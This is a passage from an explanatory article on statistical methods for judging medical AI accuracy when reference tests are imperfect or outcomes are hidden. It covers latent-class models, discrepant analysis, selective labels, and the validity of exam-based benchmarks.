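In the running example, 7.8% of patients are positive on both tests, while about 1.8% (14% × 12.5%) would be expected by chance. The model attributes the whole difference to disease, even if part of it comes from shared mistakes.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out the three assumptions of the Hui-Walter design. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, since otherwise the second population would only add more of the same data. Each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. The tests' results must also be independent of each other, given an animal's true disease status.

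The first two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. A specialist hospital and a screening programme may have very different prevalences, but the hospital's patients probably also have more severe disease, which is usually easier to detect, so both tests will be more sensitive there. It would be safer to choose two groups that differ in how common the disease is but not in how advanced it is, such as screening programmes in two regions.

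There is also a mirror-image solution in which sick people are labelled healthy and every test performs worse than chance. The evaluator has to rule it out by assuming that each test is positive more often in sick people than in healthy ones.

### Several readers and the Dawid-Skene procedure

The same idea applies when several experts label each case, and it can be used instead of a majority vote. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described the standard procedure in 1979. It alternates between estimating each case's true status and estimating the experts' error rates.

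1. Start with a rough guess for each case, such as the share of readers who call it positive.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth and work out each reader's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each case is positive, giving more weight to the better readers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose half of all cases are positive. The procedure currently estimates sensitivity and specificity at 90% for reader A and 70% for readers B and C. A calls a scan positive, and B and C call it negative. If the scan is positive, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If it is negative, the probability is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The scan is therefore positive with probability 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049), or 62%, although a majority vote would have called it negative. When the procedure next updates the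 readers' error rates, it counts this scan as 0.62 of a positive case.

Statisticians call this alternation *expectation-maximisation*, and *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* lists it among the usual ways to fit latent-class models. It can settle on a poor solution, so evaluators should run it from several starting points. It also cannot detect an error that most readers share. If three of five readers learned to overlook the same kind of lesion, the procedure will tend to overestimate their accuracy and underestimate that of the two who see it.

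### Why an AI's errors are rarely independent

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons for shared errors. The tests may measure the same thing, or they may all work better on severe disease. Both reasons apply to an AI that reads the same image as the human readers. A lesion that is too faint for the radiologist is often too faint for the AI, and a shadow that resembles a tumour can mislead both.

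Training can also make an AI's errors depend on the readers' errors, because the AI learns to repeat the mistakes in its labels. If those labels came from the same readers included in a latent-class model, adding the AI as an independent test counts the readers' opinions twice.

In the extreme case, the AI copies one reader exactly. That reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and a second, better reader has 95% for both. The evaluator enters results from all three into a latent-class model, which should be enough for a single population. Because the AI and the first reader never disagree, the model estimates 100% sensitivity and specificity for both. The model fits the data perfectly, but its estimates for the better reader are 63% and 93%, as in the first example.

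Using different readers for the training and test data removes some of this overlap, but not the part that comes from the image or from readers having been trained in a similar way. Adding a test that works differently from the scan, such as a tissue sample or a blood marker, helps more.

### What it costs to model shared errors

The usual remedy is to add terms to the model that represent shared errors. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* examined tests for a bowel infection in sheep and goats. Two of the tests measured the same biological process, so the researchers let their results be correlated among animals with the same true status. Another option is to give each patient a hidden score for how easy their disease is to detect, which raises or lowers the sensitivity of several tests at once.

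Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, tested the second approach on simulated patients whose true status they knew. Each data set had 500 patients and five tests, one representing a bacterial culture and four representing blood tests that shared errors among infected patients. When the model wrongly assumed independence, its 95% interval for the culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8% of data sets. Allowing for shared errors raised this to 97%. Assuming a perfect culture was worse than assuming independence, and the interval for the blood tests' specificity never contained the true value.

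Allowing for shared errors among infected patients barely reduced precision, even when there were no such errors, so Keddie and colleagues recommend doing it routinely. The most general model, which also allowed for shared errors among uninfected patients, was harder to fit, and between 3% and 13% of its runs failed technical checks.

With real patients, nobody knows which version is right. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed data on melioidosis, a bacterial infection, from 320 adults with fever in a hospital in northeast Thailand. Each patient had four antibody tests and a culture. In the model, the culture could not give a false positive.

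| Patients in whom the antibody tests may share errors | Sensitivity of culture (95% interval) | Specificity of one antibody test, the IgG test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% (53% to 69%) | 76% |
| Infected | 60% (52% to 69%) | 74% |
| Uninfected | 74% (59% to 97%) | 62% |
| Both | 67% (57% to 79%) | 65% |

The model in the last row predicted the data best, but the two above it came close. The estimated share of infections that a culture misses could be 40% or 26%, depending on which of two similarly good models the statistician chose.

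A latent class model that fits the data well does not necessarily give the right accuracies. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different kinds of shared error all fitted well but gave different accuracies. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues examined whether the standard statistical checks detect shared errors when the model assumes there are none, and found problems with them. With three tests in one population, all seven observations are needed to estimate the seven unknowns, so none are left to check the model.

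A Bayesian analysis can include outside knowledge as a *prior*, a range of values that the evaluator considers plausible before seeing the data. For example, a laboratory may have good reason to think its culture almost never gives a false positive. But when the data can't distinguish between two explanations, which one the analysis supports depends on the prior, so the result is partly the evaluator's opinion. As the correction formula showed, a difference of two percentage points in specificity can change the result substantially.

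It is therefore best to choose the likely forms of shared error before seeing the results, based on how the tests work, and to report the AI's accuracy under each. If its sensitivity stays between 85% and 90%, the uncertainty about shared errors matters little. If it ranges from 70% to 95%, the study hasn't measured sensitivity well enough to support a claim about it, and reporting only the best-fitting model's estimate would hide this.

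### Combining several tests into one reference

A *composite reference standard* avoids most of this modelling. The evaluator combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule, such as counting a patient as ill if either of two tests is positive, and leaves the AI out of the rule. The result is easy to understand and repeat. For typhoid, Storey and colleagues prefer composites to latent-class models partly for this reason.

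But combining tests does not always improve the reference. Suppose the evaluator in the running example adds a second reference test with the same accuracy as the first, and all errors are independent. The AI's true sensitivity and specificity are still 95%.

| Rule for calling a patient ill | Sensitivity of the reference | Specificity of the reference | AI's apparent sensitivity | AI's apparent specificity |
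| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First test positive | 80% | 95% | 63% | 93% |
| Either test positive | 96% | 90% | 52% | 95% |
| Both tests positive | 64% | 99.8% | 92% | 92% |

The "either" rule detects nearly every sick patient but makes the estimate of the AI's sensitivity worse, because when only 10% of patients are ill, a small increase in false alarms adds many healthy people to the group the reference classifies as ill. The "both" rule works better at this prevalence, but if half the patients were ill, its estimate of the AI's specificity would be only 71%.

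*Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) concludes that the "either" rule is guaranteed to improve on a single reference only if each component has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are unrelated to those of the new test. The typhoid example of Storey and colleagues breaks the first condition. Their composite requires a fever plus a positive result on either a blood culture or a second test that is 85% sensitive and 85% specific. If errors are independent, a new test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to have a sensitivity of 52.5% when judged against this composite. Judging it against the blood culture alone would have given the correct 80%.

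Storey and colleagues still make a reasonable case for agreeing on one composite reference. The 20 typhoid studies that used a composite defined it in many different ways, and nobody can compare results measured against different references. A shared composite would help to rank new tests in similar patients, but it wouldn't make their estimated sensitivities correct.

### Retesting only the disagreements

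In *discrepant analysis*, the evaluator compares the AI with the reference and uses a further test, the resolver, only on patients for whom the two disagree. Agreement can therefore only rise, and mistakes shared by the AI and the reference go undetected. Asking experts to re-examine only the cases where the AI disagreed with them has the same flaw. Discrepant analysis does save money, and it seems fair to check whether the reference was wrong when the AI disagreed with it.

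The bias is easiest to see when the resolver gives no information about the patients. In the running example, the AI and the reference disagree on 2,170 patients. Suppose the evaluator settles each of these cases by tossing a coin. About half the tosses favour the AI, which raises its apparent sensitivity from 63% to 82% and its apparent specificity from 93% to 96%.

A perfect resolver would give estimates of 96% and 95%, close to the truth, because in this example the two tests are rarely wrong on the same case. If the AI had repeated the reference test's mistakes, there would be few disagreements to retest, and even a perfect resolver would leave most of the errors uncorrected.

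Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that experts typically advise against the method, but it is still used. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers investigated 62 disagreements about germs in spinal fluid, left 34 unresolved, and reported that positive agreement had improved to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes a better practice, in which researchers also investigated disagreements but didn't use the findings to recalculate the test's performance.

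It is worth investigating disagreements to find out why a test fails. To revise the reported accuracy figures, the evaluator must also retest a random sample of the agreements and weight the results to account for the sampling.

### Newer methods

*Ensemble‐based label adjudication (EBLA)* (Gutierrez and Papa, 2026) replaces the resolver with a group of AI models. It starts with the cases on which two imperfect methods agree. If each method is wrong 15% of the time and their errors are unrelated, only about 3% of these agreed labels are wrong. Five different models learn from the agreed cases, using information that neither method used, and then vote on the cases where the methods disagree.

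Gutierrez and Papa tested this procedure on 569 breast samples with confirmed diagnoses. They made two copies of the diagnoses, introduced random errors into 15% of each, and treated the copies as two imperfect methods. The vote raised the accuracy of the labels from 85% to 97%, so the procedure can recover labels when errors are random and the other information predicts the diagnosis very well. The 97% applies only to the labels after the vote, and the new method being evaluated was still wrong in 15% of cases.

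The same distinction matters in Gutierrez and Papa's clinical example, which compares a measure of breathing effort with an observer's rating of breathlessness. They made 281 comparisons in 45 patients on ventilators who couldn't communicate. After the vote, the measure's reported specificity rose from 88% to 94%, because 14 of its 27 false alarms became true negatives. But they think the measure had probably overestimated breathlessness in these 14 cases. If so, the observer was right and the cases should have stayed false alarms. Gutierrez and Papa present the method as a check on how much errors in the reference might matter. It should be read beside the ordinary results and should not replace them.

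*A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations* (Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes SUDO, short for "pseudo-label discrepancy", a method for when a hospital has an AI's predictions for its own patients but no labels. SUDO sorts the predictions into bands, such as all the skin lesions to which the AI gives a 20% to 30% chance of being cancer. It temporarily labels every lesion in a band as cancer and trains a small model to tell these lesions from known harmless ones. It then labels the same lesions harmless and trains a second model to tell them from known cancers. SUDO tests both models on older images with trusted labels. If the first model does much better, the band probably consists mostly of cancers. If they do about equally well, the band is a mixture, and a person should review it.

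On 656 skin images, the gap between the two models correlated with the actual share of cancers in each band, at 0.76 for one AI and at least 0.84 for the other. The ranking of the two AIs also matched their true order. In unlabeled notes from cancer clinics, patients whom an AI had reliably classed as functioning well lived for a median of 1.87 years, compared with 0.68 years for those classed as functioning poorly. This difference in survival is good external evidence for the method.

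SUDO still needs trusted labels for the older images. In a simulation, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.33 when Kiyasseh and colleagues flipped half of those labels at random. They didn't test consistent errors, which are more likely. If the older labels came from dentists who overlooked faint lesions on X-rays, SUDO would probably treat similar lesions as healthy at the new hospital.

Some AI systems produce a measurement, such as the size of a tumour, rather than a yes or no. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NGSE-Corr*, rank several measurement methods without knowing the true values. They assume that for each method

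measured value = slope × true value + constant error + random noise,

and they allow the noise to be correlated between methods, because methods that process the same scan inherit the same flaws in it. A latent-class model sorts patients into two hidden groups, but here the hidden quantity is a number, which they assume follows a flexible bell-like or skewed distribution. They rank the methods by noise divided by slope. A method with a noise of 0.30 and a slope of 0.90 scores 0.33, and one with a noise of 0.20 and a slope of 1.10 scores 0.18, which is better.

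The main test of the evaluation method simulated a trial of three ways to measure radioactivity in the organs of men treated for prostate cancer. With 50 virtual patients, the evaluation method identified the most precise of the three in 95 of 100 simulated trials and ranked all three correctly in 91. In simpler simulations, it ranked them correctly about 80% of the time when the true values were skewed, but only 53% of the time when they were symmetric. Comparing three ways of measuring involves 16 unknowns, and there are only nine averages, spreads and correlations to estimate them from. The remaining information has to come from the shape of the distribution and from limits that the researchers set in advance, which may be why the evaluation method did worse with symmetric values.

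The ranking compares methods only on precision, so a method that always overstates a dose by the same amount could come first. That would be dangerous if doctors used its estimates to decide how much radiation an organ could tolerate. Liu and colleagues state this limit, and they haven't yet tested their method on real patients.

### Whether the hidden class is the disease

Latent-class analysis uses no direct measurement of the disease. It finds the two groups that best explain why the tests agree, and the evaluator then labels one of them "diseased". With four antibody tests, the "diseased" group might be people who have ever had the infection, including those who recovered years ago. With an AI and three radiologists reading the same X-rays, it might be people whose X-rays look abnormal. There may also be more than two groups, such as people with no disease, mild disease and severe disease.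 Keddie and colleagues cite work showing that forcing three groups into two can bias the estimates.

Defenders can reply that every reference standard requires a similar inference. A panel's verdict is not the disease itself either, and the model at least allows for errors in every test. Evaluators can also use other evidence to link the hidden group to the disease. The melioidosis model included a culture, and a culture that grows the bacterium is strong evidence of infection however the antibody tests perform. Later events can also help. If the patients the model classifies as ill develop complications, or recover on the specific treatment, the label is probably correct.

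This reply works only when such a tie exists. If every test in the model is a reading of the same X-ray, and nobody follows up with the patients, the safest description of the hidden group is "people whose X-rays look diseased to readers of this kind".

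## Handling outcomes that testing and treatment decisions hide

The methods in the previous section need a reference result for every patient, even if it is sometimes wrong, but hospital records rarely contain a result for everyone. A biopsy result exists only if a doctor ordered the biopsy, and if treatment is withdrawn from a patient in a coma, nobody finds out whether the patient would have woken. Outcomes that are recorded only when an earlier decision allowed them to be observed are called *selective labels*. *Verification bias* is the error that comes from calculating accuracy using only the tested patients. Medical statisticians described this bias decades before machine-learning researchers formalised selective labels in 2017, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer recount in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026).

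### Three answers from the same data

Suppose an AI flags 200 of 1,000 patients as likely to have a disease. Doctors then test some of the flagged patients and some of the unflagged ones, using a test that is always correct.

| | Patients | Tested | Positive | Untested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by the AI | 200 | 120 | 30 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 100 | 2 | 700 |

Among the tested patients, 32 have the disease and the AI flagged 30 of them, so its sensitivity among them is 94%. This figure is right for all patients only if the AI flagged the same share of the sick among untested patients. That is unlikely, because doctors tested 60% of the flagged patients but only 12.5% of the others, and any case the AI missed is among those others.

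The usual correction assumes that within each group, tested and untested patients are equally likely to have the disease. Under this assumption, 25% of the 200 flagged patients (50 people) and 2% of the other 800 (16 people) have the disease, so the AI's sensitivity is 50 / 66, or 76%.

Without any assumption about which of the 780 untested patients are ill, the AI's sensitivity could be anywhere from 4% to 98%. It is 30 / 732, or 4%, if all 700 untested patients the AI didn't flag have the disease and none of the 80 it flagged do. It is 110 / 112, or 98%, if all 80 flagged patients have the disease and none of the 700 others do.

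Specificity is distorted in the opposite direction. It is 52% among tested patients, 84% after the correction, and between 37% and 90% with no assumption. The correction leaves the positive predictive value at 25%, because this measure concerns only flagged patients. But it could be anywhere from 15% to 55% if the doctors had good reasons for choosing which flagged patients to test.

### When doctors know something the AI doesn't

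Doctors usually do have such reasons. They can see that a patient is pale and sweating, and they may have a blood result that the AI never received. Schubert and colleagues show that this can reverse an AI's results as well as blur them.

An AI might predict blocked heart arteries from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some blockages don't show on an ECG, but doctors suspect them from symptoms and blood tests.

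| ECG | Patients | Ill | Tested | Ill among the tested | Ill among the untested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks normal | 1,000 | 50 | 90 | 45 (50%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Looks abnormal | 1,000 | 200 | 600 | 180 (30%) | 20 (5%) |

An abnormal ECG quadruples the risk in the full population. Among tested patients, though, those with normal ECGs have the higher risk, because doctors test people with normal ECGs only when something else worries them. A model trained on the tested patients would therefore rank untested patients in reverse order of risk. Giving extra weight to tested patients with normal ECGs to make up for their small number doesn't help, because half of them are ill regardless of the weight. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weights based only on the model's input did not prevent the reversal. Weights that also used the doctors' extra information did, but an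 evaluator seldom has that information.

The same team found the pattern in real emergency departments. They trained three ECG models on patients who had cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart's arteries to look for blockages. The label was whether the patient received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Among catheterised patients, the models' areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.740 to 0.770. For patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the team used major cardiac events in the next 30 days as a stand-in for that label, and the areas fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

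The choice of label strongly affected the scores. The researchers trained more models on a Chinese dataset in which every patient had their arteries examined. A model trained to detect a fully blocked artery, which usually leaves a trace on the ECG, scored 0.709 on the untested American patients. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which often leaves no trace, scored 0.310. These results fit the explanation well, although some of the 30-day events were unrelated to a missed blockage.

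### Ways to narrow the range

The most reliable remedy is to test a random sample of the patients whom doctors left untested. Suppose the hospital in the first example tests 40 of the 80 untested patients the AI flagged and finds 4 ill, then tests 100 of the 700 it didn't flag and finds 1. Scaling up these results gives about 8 more cases in the flagged group and 7 in the unflagged group, so the estimated sensitivity is 38 / 47, or 81%. But one case in a sample of 100 is compatible with 1 to about 36 cases among the 700, so the sensitivity could be as low as 50% or as high as 93%. Most of the extra tests should therefore go to patients the AI didn't flag. Random testing is hard to justify when the test is invasive, and the estimate will be biased if the patients who refuse differ from those who agree.

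Differences in how often doctors test can partly replace a random sample. Suppose one doctor saw 50 of the unflagged patients, tested 25 and found 1 ill. Between 1 and 26 of her 50 patients have the disease, or 2% to 52%. If patients reach doctors by chance, roughly the same range applies to all 800 unflagged patients, which puts the number of cases between 16 and 416. Without her data, the range would be 2 to 702. This calculation ignores the sampling error in such a small group. The method fails if doctors who test more also see sicker patients, and it gives no information about patients whom no doctor would test.

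An evaluator can also narrow the range with an assumption weak enough to defend, an approach called *partial identification*. For example, it may be reasonable to assume that untested patients are no more likely to be ill than tested patients in the same group. Then at most 20 of the 80 untested patients in one group and 14 of the 700 in the other are ill, and the sensitivity lies between 65% and 96%. The assumption fails if doctors overlook some of the sickest patients or consider them too frail for the test.

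A range can be enough to settle a comparison. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show how to tell when an existing algorithm can be improved on, for certain measures of accuracy and fairness. They construct a replacement that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

Following up untested patients is cheaper than testing them, and it can reveal missed cases because untreated disease often becomes apparent later. But some missed cases never cause problems, some later events have other causes, and a hospital's records may not show what happens to patients who go elsewhere.

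When no later event can reveal the outcome, experts can estimate it. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) propose inferring missing labels from experts' decisions in cases where experts consistently make the same decision. They argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. One reason is that if doctors never test a certain kind of patient, the data include no tested patients of that kind to give extra weight to. Expert decisions can provide labels for such patients, but these labels, like a panel's verdict, include any mistake the experts share.

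### Testing for heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, combined follow-up with differences in testing rates. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or bypass surgery. They trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, then checked it on patients who weren't in the training data.

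Many tests were poor value. About 1% of tested patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk needed treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, which seems acceptable, but 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. Evaluating the tests that were done was relatively easy because every patient had a result.

The model's predictions were harder to evaluate for untested patients. If the predictions were correct, testing the high-risk patients in this group would have produced 2,738 positive results, but doctors had found only 266 in the same set of records. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added ECGs, which had been available to doctors but not to the model, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients, so doctors evidently had good reasons for leaving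 many of them untested.

Instead of filling in the missing test results, the researchers counted deaths and serious cardiac events in the 30 days after each visit. They compared the rate with 2%, the level at which clinical guidelines recommend considering a test. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients, but 15.6% in the highest of ten risk bands and 6.8% in the next. Those two bands together held fewer than 1% of untested patients.

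Among high-risk untested patients who hadn't had even an ECG, 4.3% had an event. Doctors probably didn't suspect a heart problem in these patients, because they give an ECG to almost anyone they suspect of one, whether or not they plan to treat. Frailty is therefore unlikely to explain why doctors didn't test them.

The best evidence comes from a natural experiment in which some triage shifts sent more patients for testing than others, and a patient's shift depended on when they arrived. Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health. Among those at highest predicted risk, it lowered the death rate over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. This comparison assumes that the shifts had similar patients. They mostly did, though predicted risk was very slightly higher on the high-testing shifts, which should, if anything,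 have made the benefit look smaller.

The problem's existence is much more certain than its size. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that the missing tests equal 15.6% to 99.5% of the number doctors already order, depending on which patients one assumes would benefit.

Several differences could explain why this model ranked untested patients sensibly while the ECG models ranked them backwards. It had 16,405 pieces of information about each patient, so doctors' decisions depended less on facts it lacked. Its inputs also included a prediction of later events learned from the untested patients. The follow-up data were probably cleaner too, because Mullainathan and Obermeyer had excluded people aged 80 or over and those with illnesses such as advanced cancer. In the ECG study, 12.7% of untested visits were followed by a major event, which suggests that many of those patients were seriously ill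 for other reasons.

### Who might have woken after a cardiac arrest

Follow-up can't help when the decision itself ends the patient's life. People whose hearts have been restarted often remain in a coma, and doctors and families must decide how long to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken. Counting every such death as a failure to recover trains a model to predict when doctors stopped treatment as well as who could have recovered. It can also create a self-fulfilling prophecy, because each death seems to confirm that the patient had no chance of recovery.

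*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre. The outcome under continued treatment was unknown for 1,431 of them, because 867 died after doctors withdrew life support for a poor neurological outlook and the rest died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Half of the withdrawals came within 76 hours of the arrest, yet a quarter of the patients who woke took more than 91 hours to do so. Doctors also limit treatment when the outlook is unclear. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that, in another patient group, they limited it early for about a third of those with an indeterminate prognosis.

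Without assumptions about the missing outcomes, the share of patients with a good outcome could be anywhere from 26% to 86%, a range Elmer and colleagues call too broad to be useful. They therefore asked 38 international specialists to review the cases by video in groups of three or four, with brain scans and other records. Each specialist then separately estimated how likely the patient would have been to regain consciousness and leave hospital alive if life support had continued, choosing from seven answers that ranged from "no chance" to "more likely than not".

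In 63.8% of the cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. That criterion is easy to meet, and it would be easier still if more experts reviewed each case. All the experts put the chance at 1% or more in only 15.9% of cases, and they disagreed about whether it reached 1% in nearly half. At least one expert put it at 10% or more in 14.2% of cases.

Nobody can check these estimates directly. The researchers included 30 cases of patients who had recovered, with the outcome removed, and the experts' most pessimistic estimate was a 25% to 50% chance of recovery. So the experts can recognise a patient who is likely to wake, but this test doesn't show whether patients they give a 1% chance would wake 1% of the time, which is what matters when a family is deciding whether to stop treatment. The experts also knew that the patients with unknown outcomes had died, and their own experience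 came from a field where withdrawing treatment prevents anyone from learning whether the patient would have woken.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used the estimates to evaluate prediction models on almost the same patients. For the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, they scored each model by the area under the ROC curve and the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 for none). Lower Brier scores are better. For the other 1,429 patients, they measured the average distance between the model's prediction and the experts' mean estimate.

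| Model | Area under the curve, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, hidden outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network trained on known outcomes | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| The same, pulled moderately towards the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| The same, pulled strongly towards the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |
| Decision trees trained on known outcomes | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
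| Decision trees, all hidden outcomes counted as no recovery | 0.873 | 0.193 | 0.140 |
| Decision trees trained on the experts' mean estimates too | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |

The three neural networks have similar areas under the curve, but their predictions for patients with hidden outcomes differ widely. The first network's estimates of these patients' chances of recovery differ from the experts' by about 41 percentage points and are mostly too high. The third agrees closely with the experts, but only because it gives nearly everyone a low chance, including patients who recovered. Its Brier score is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% for every patient. Weighting the known cases to resemble the whole group barely helped, reducing the gap between the decision trees' estimates and the experts' from 0.405 to 0.390.

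*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), the earlier study that the team built on, also found that different reasonable ways of filling in the hidden outcomes lead to different predictions, even when the models perform similarly on known outcomes.

Agreement with the experts is a weak test by itself. The decision trees that treated every hidden outcome as a failure to recover agreed more closely with the experts than those trained on the experts' own estimates. Most of the estimates were near zero, so a model can score well by predicting a low chance of recovery for every patient, which is the error the study was designed to avoid.

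A good model may not do well on both scores. Suppose that among patients who look alike on admission, 40% will have a known outcome, with a 70% recovery rate, and 60% will have a hidden one, with a 5% chance of recovery. A doctor using the model on the first day can't tell which group a patient will be in, so the right prediction is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 5%, or 31%. That will look too low for the first group and too high for the second. Shen and colleagues are right to report the two scores separately, but the best model for bedside use may not rank first on either.

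### Alarms that prevent the event they predict

When staff act on an AI's alarms, they may prevent the events it predicted, and the records then make correct alarms look false. Suppose an AI flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without extra care, 60 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate, so the AI has a sensitivity of 75% and a positive predictive value of 60%. Nurses respond to every alarm and prevent 40 of the 60 events. The records now show 20 events among flagged patients and 20 among the others, which gives a sensitivity of 50% and a positive predictive value of 20%. The 40 patients the AI helped to save count as false alarms. Both measures would fall further if the nurses prevented more events. If the hospital retrains the AI on these records, the new version will underestimate the risk such patients face without extra care.

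Treatment decisions can also make a wrong prediction look correct by causing the predicted outcome. If a model predicts that a comatose patient has no chance of waking and doctors withdraw life support because of it, the prediction will be counted as correct when the patient dies, even if the patient could have recovered.

Evaluators should state whether the AI is meant to predict what will happen if staff don't respond to its alarms or what will happen if they do. To estimate what happens without a response, a hospital can run the AI for a few months and record its alarms without showing them to anyone. Doctors will still treat the patients they are worried about, so this measures the risk under existing care, not the risk without any care. After launch, the hospital can record what staff did about each alarm, or withhold some alarms at random, which amounts to a trial.

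Another option is to count an alarm as correct if a test, such as a blood culture for a suspected infection, confirms the problem before treatment starts. This gives credit for alarms that prevented harm, but it brings back verification bias, because staff order more tests for flagged patients. If doctors trusted the AI enough to test only the patients it flagged, its sensitivity among tested patients would be 100%, however many cases it missed.

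## Scoring an AI's written medical advice

An evaluator couldn't tell whether an AI had given patients good advice even from a complete record of what happened to them. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his chest has felt tight on the stairs for two days and asks whether he can wait for his Monday appointment. It might be acceptable to tell him to call an ambulance, to send him to an emergency department today, or to ask first whether he has pain now. Telling him to wait would be dangerous, even if he waited and came to no harm. In practice, the evaluator usually doesn't learn what he did.

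Evaluators could judge the reasoning instead of the result, but clinical reasoning, like pain or depression, can't be measured directly. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), a review of scoring tools, reports that medical educators have no agreed definition of it. Evaluators mostly rely on three substitutes.

| Method | What the evaluator observes | What the evaluator infers | Evidence for the link |
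| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examination questions | How often the model picks the official answer | It can apply medical knowledge to patients | Comparisons with patient records, which are rare |
| Rubrics graded by physicians | Whether a physician thinks a reply meets each criterion on a list | The reply would serve a patient well | Physicians' expertise and how far they agree |
| Grading by another model | Whether that model thinks the reply meets each criterion | A physician would have said the same | Agreement with physicians on a sample of replies |

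### Examination questions

MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring method), consists of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models tested their models on public benchmarks built from exams. Licensing exams were designed for people who have also spent years with patients. A model has no such experience, so separate evidence is needed that its exam score reflects clinical ability.

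To look for that evidence, the researchers matched each MedQA question to ten notes from a large academic hospital. In every matched note, the doctor's assessment and plan mentioned the drug or diagnosis that correctly answered the question. The researchers then tested seven models on both the questions and the real cases.

| Model | Exam questions correct | Patient cases correct | Cases correct when the matching exam answer was correct |
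| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PMY MedLLama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

The exam was a poor guide to which model would do best on real cases. Llama 3 came sixth on the exam and first on the cases, while GPT-4 came second on the exam and sixth on the cases. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.06, or 0.18 without GPT-4, which often gave no answer to the real cases. But seven models are too few to rule out a strong relationship.

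Alaa and colleagues also compare the last two columns and conclude that a correct exam answer adds little. This comparison understates the link between exam answers and patient cases, because the overall score on patient cases includes the cases whose exam question the model got right. A fairer comparison is between those cases and the ones whose exam question it got wrong. The table implies that PMY MedLLama solved only about (36% − 0.75 × 45%) / 0.25 = 9% of the cases whose question it got wrong, against 45% of the cases whose question it got right. For GPT-4, the figures are about 26% and 29%. An exam question can therefore show whether some models know a particular fact, even if the total score doesn't show which model to use.

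The exam is easier in several ways. It offers a list of answers, and every model did worse as the list got longer. Its case descriptions contain only what the question needs, while real notes are full of irrelevant detail. A larger share of its questions are about diagnosis and a smaller share are about treatment. On the real cases, an answer counts as correct if it matches the judgment of the doctor who wrote the note, who may have been wrong. All seven models are now old, so these scores don't describe current systems, but a newer model's higher exam score would still need to be checked against real cases.

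Medical benchmarks are rarely checked against performance in clinical practice. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 of them for evidence that their scores go with such performance. It found no discussion of the question for 45% of the benchmarks and only theoretical discussion for another 53%. Just one benchmark came with any data, which the reviewers call preliminary. The exact shares are uncertain, because the percentages fit a total of 53 benchmarks better than 56 and some of the review's other counts differ between its main text and its appendix. The reviewers were also three language-processing researchers who started from scores suggested by a model. Neither problem is likely to change the overall finding that such evidence is rare.

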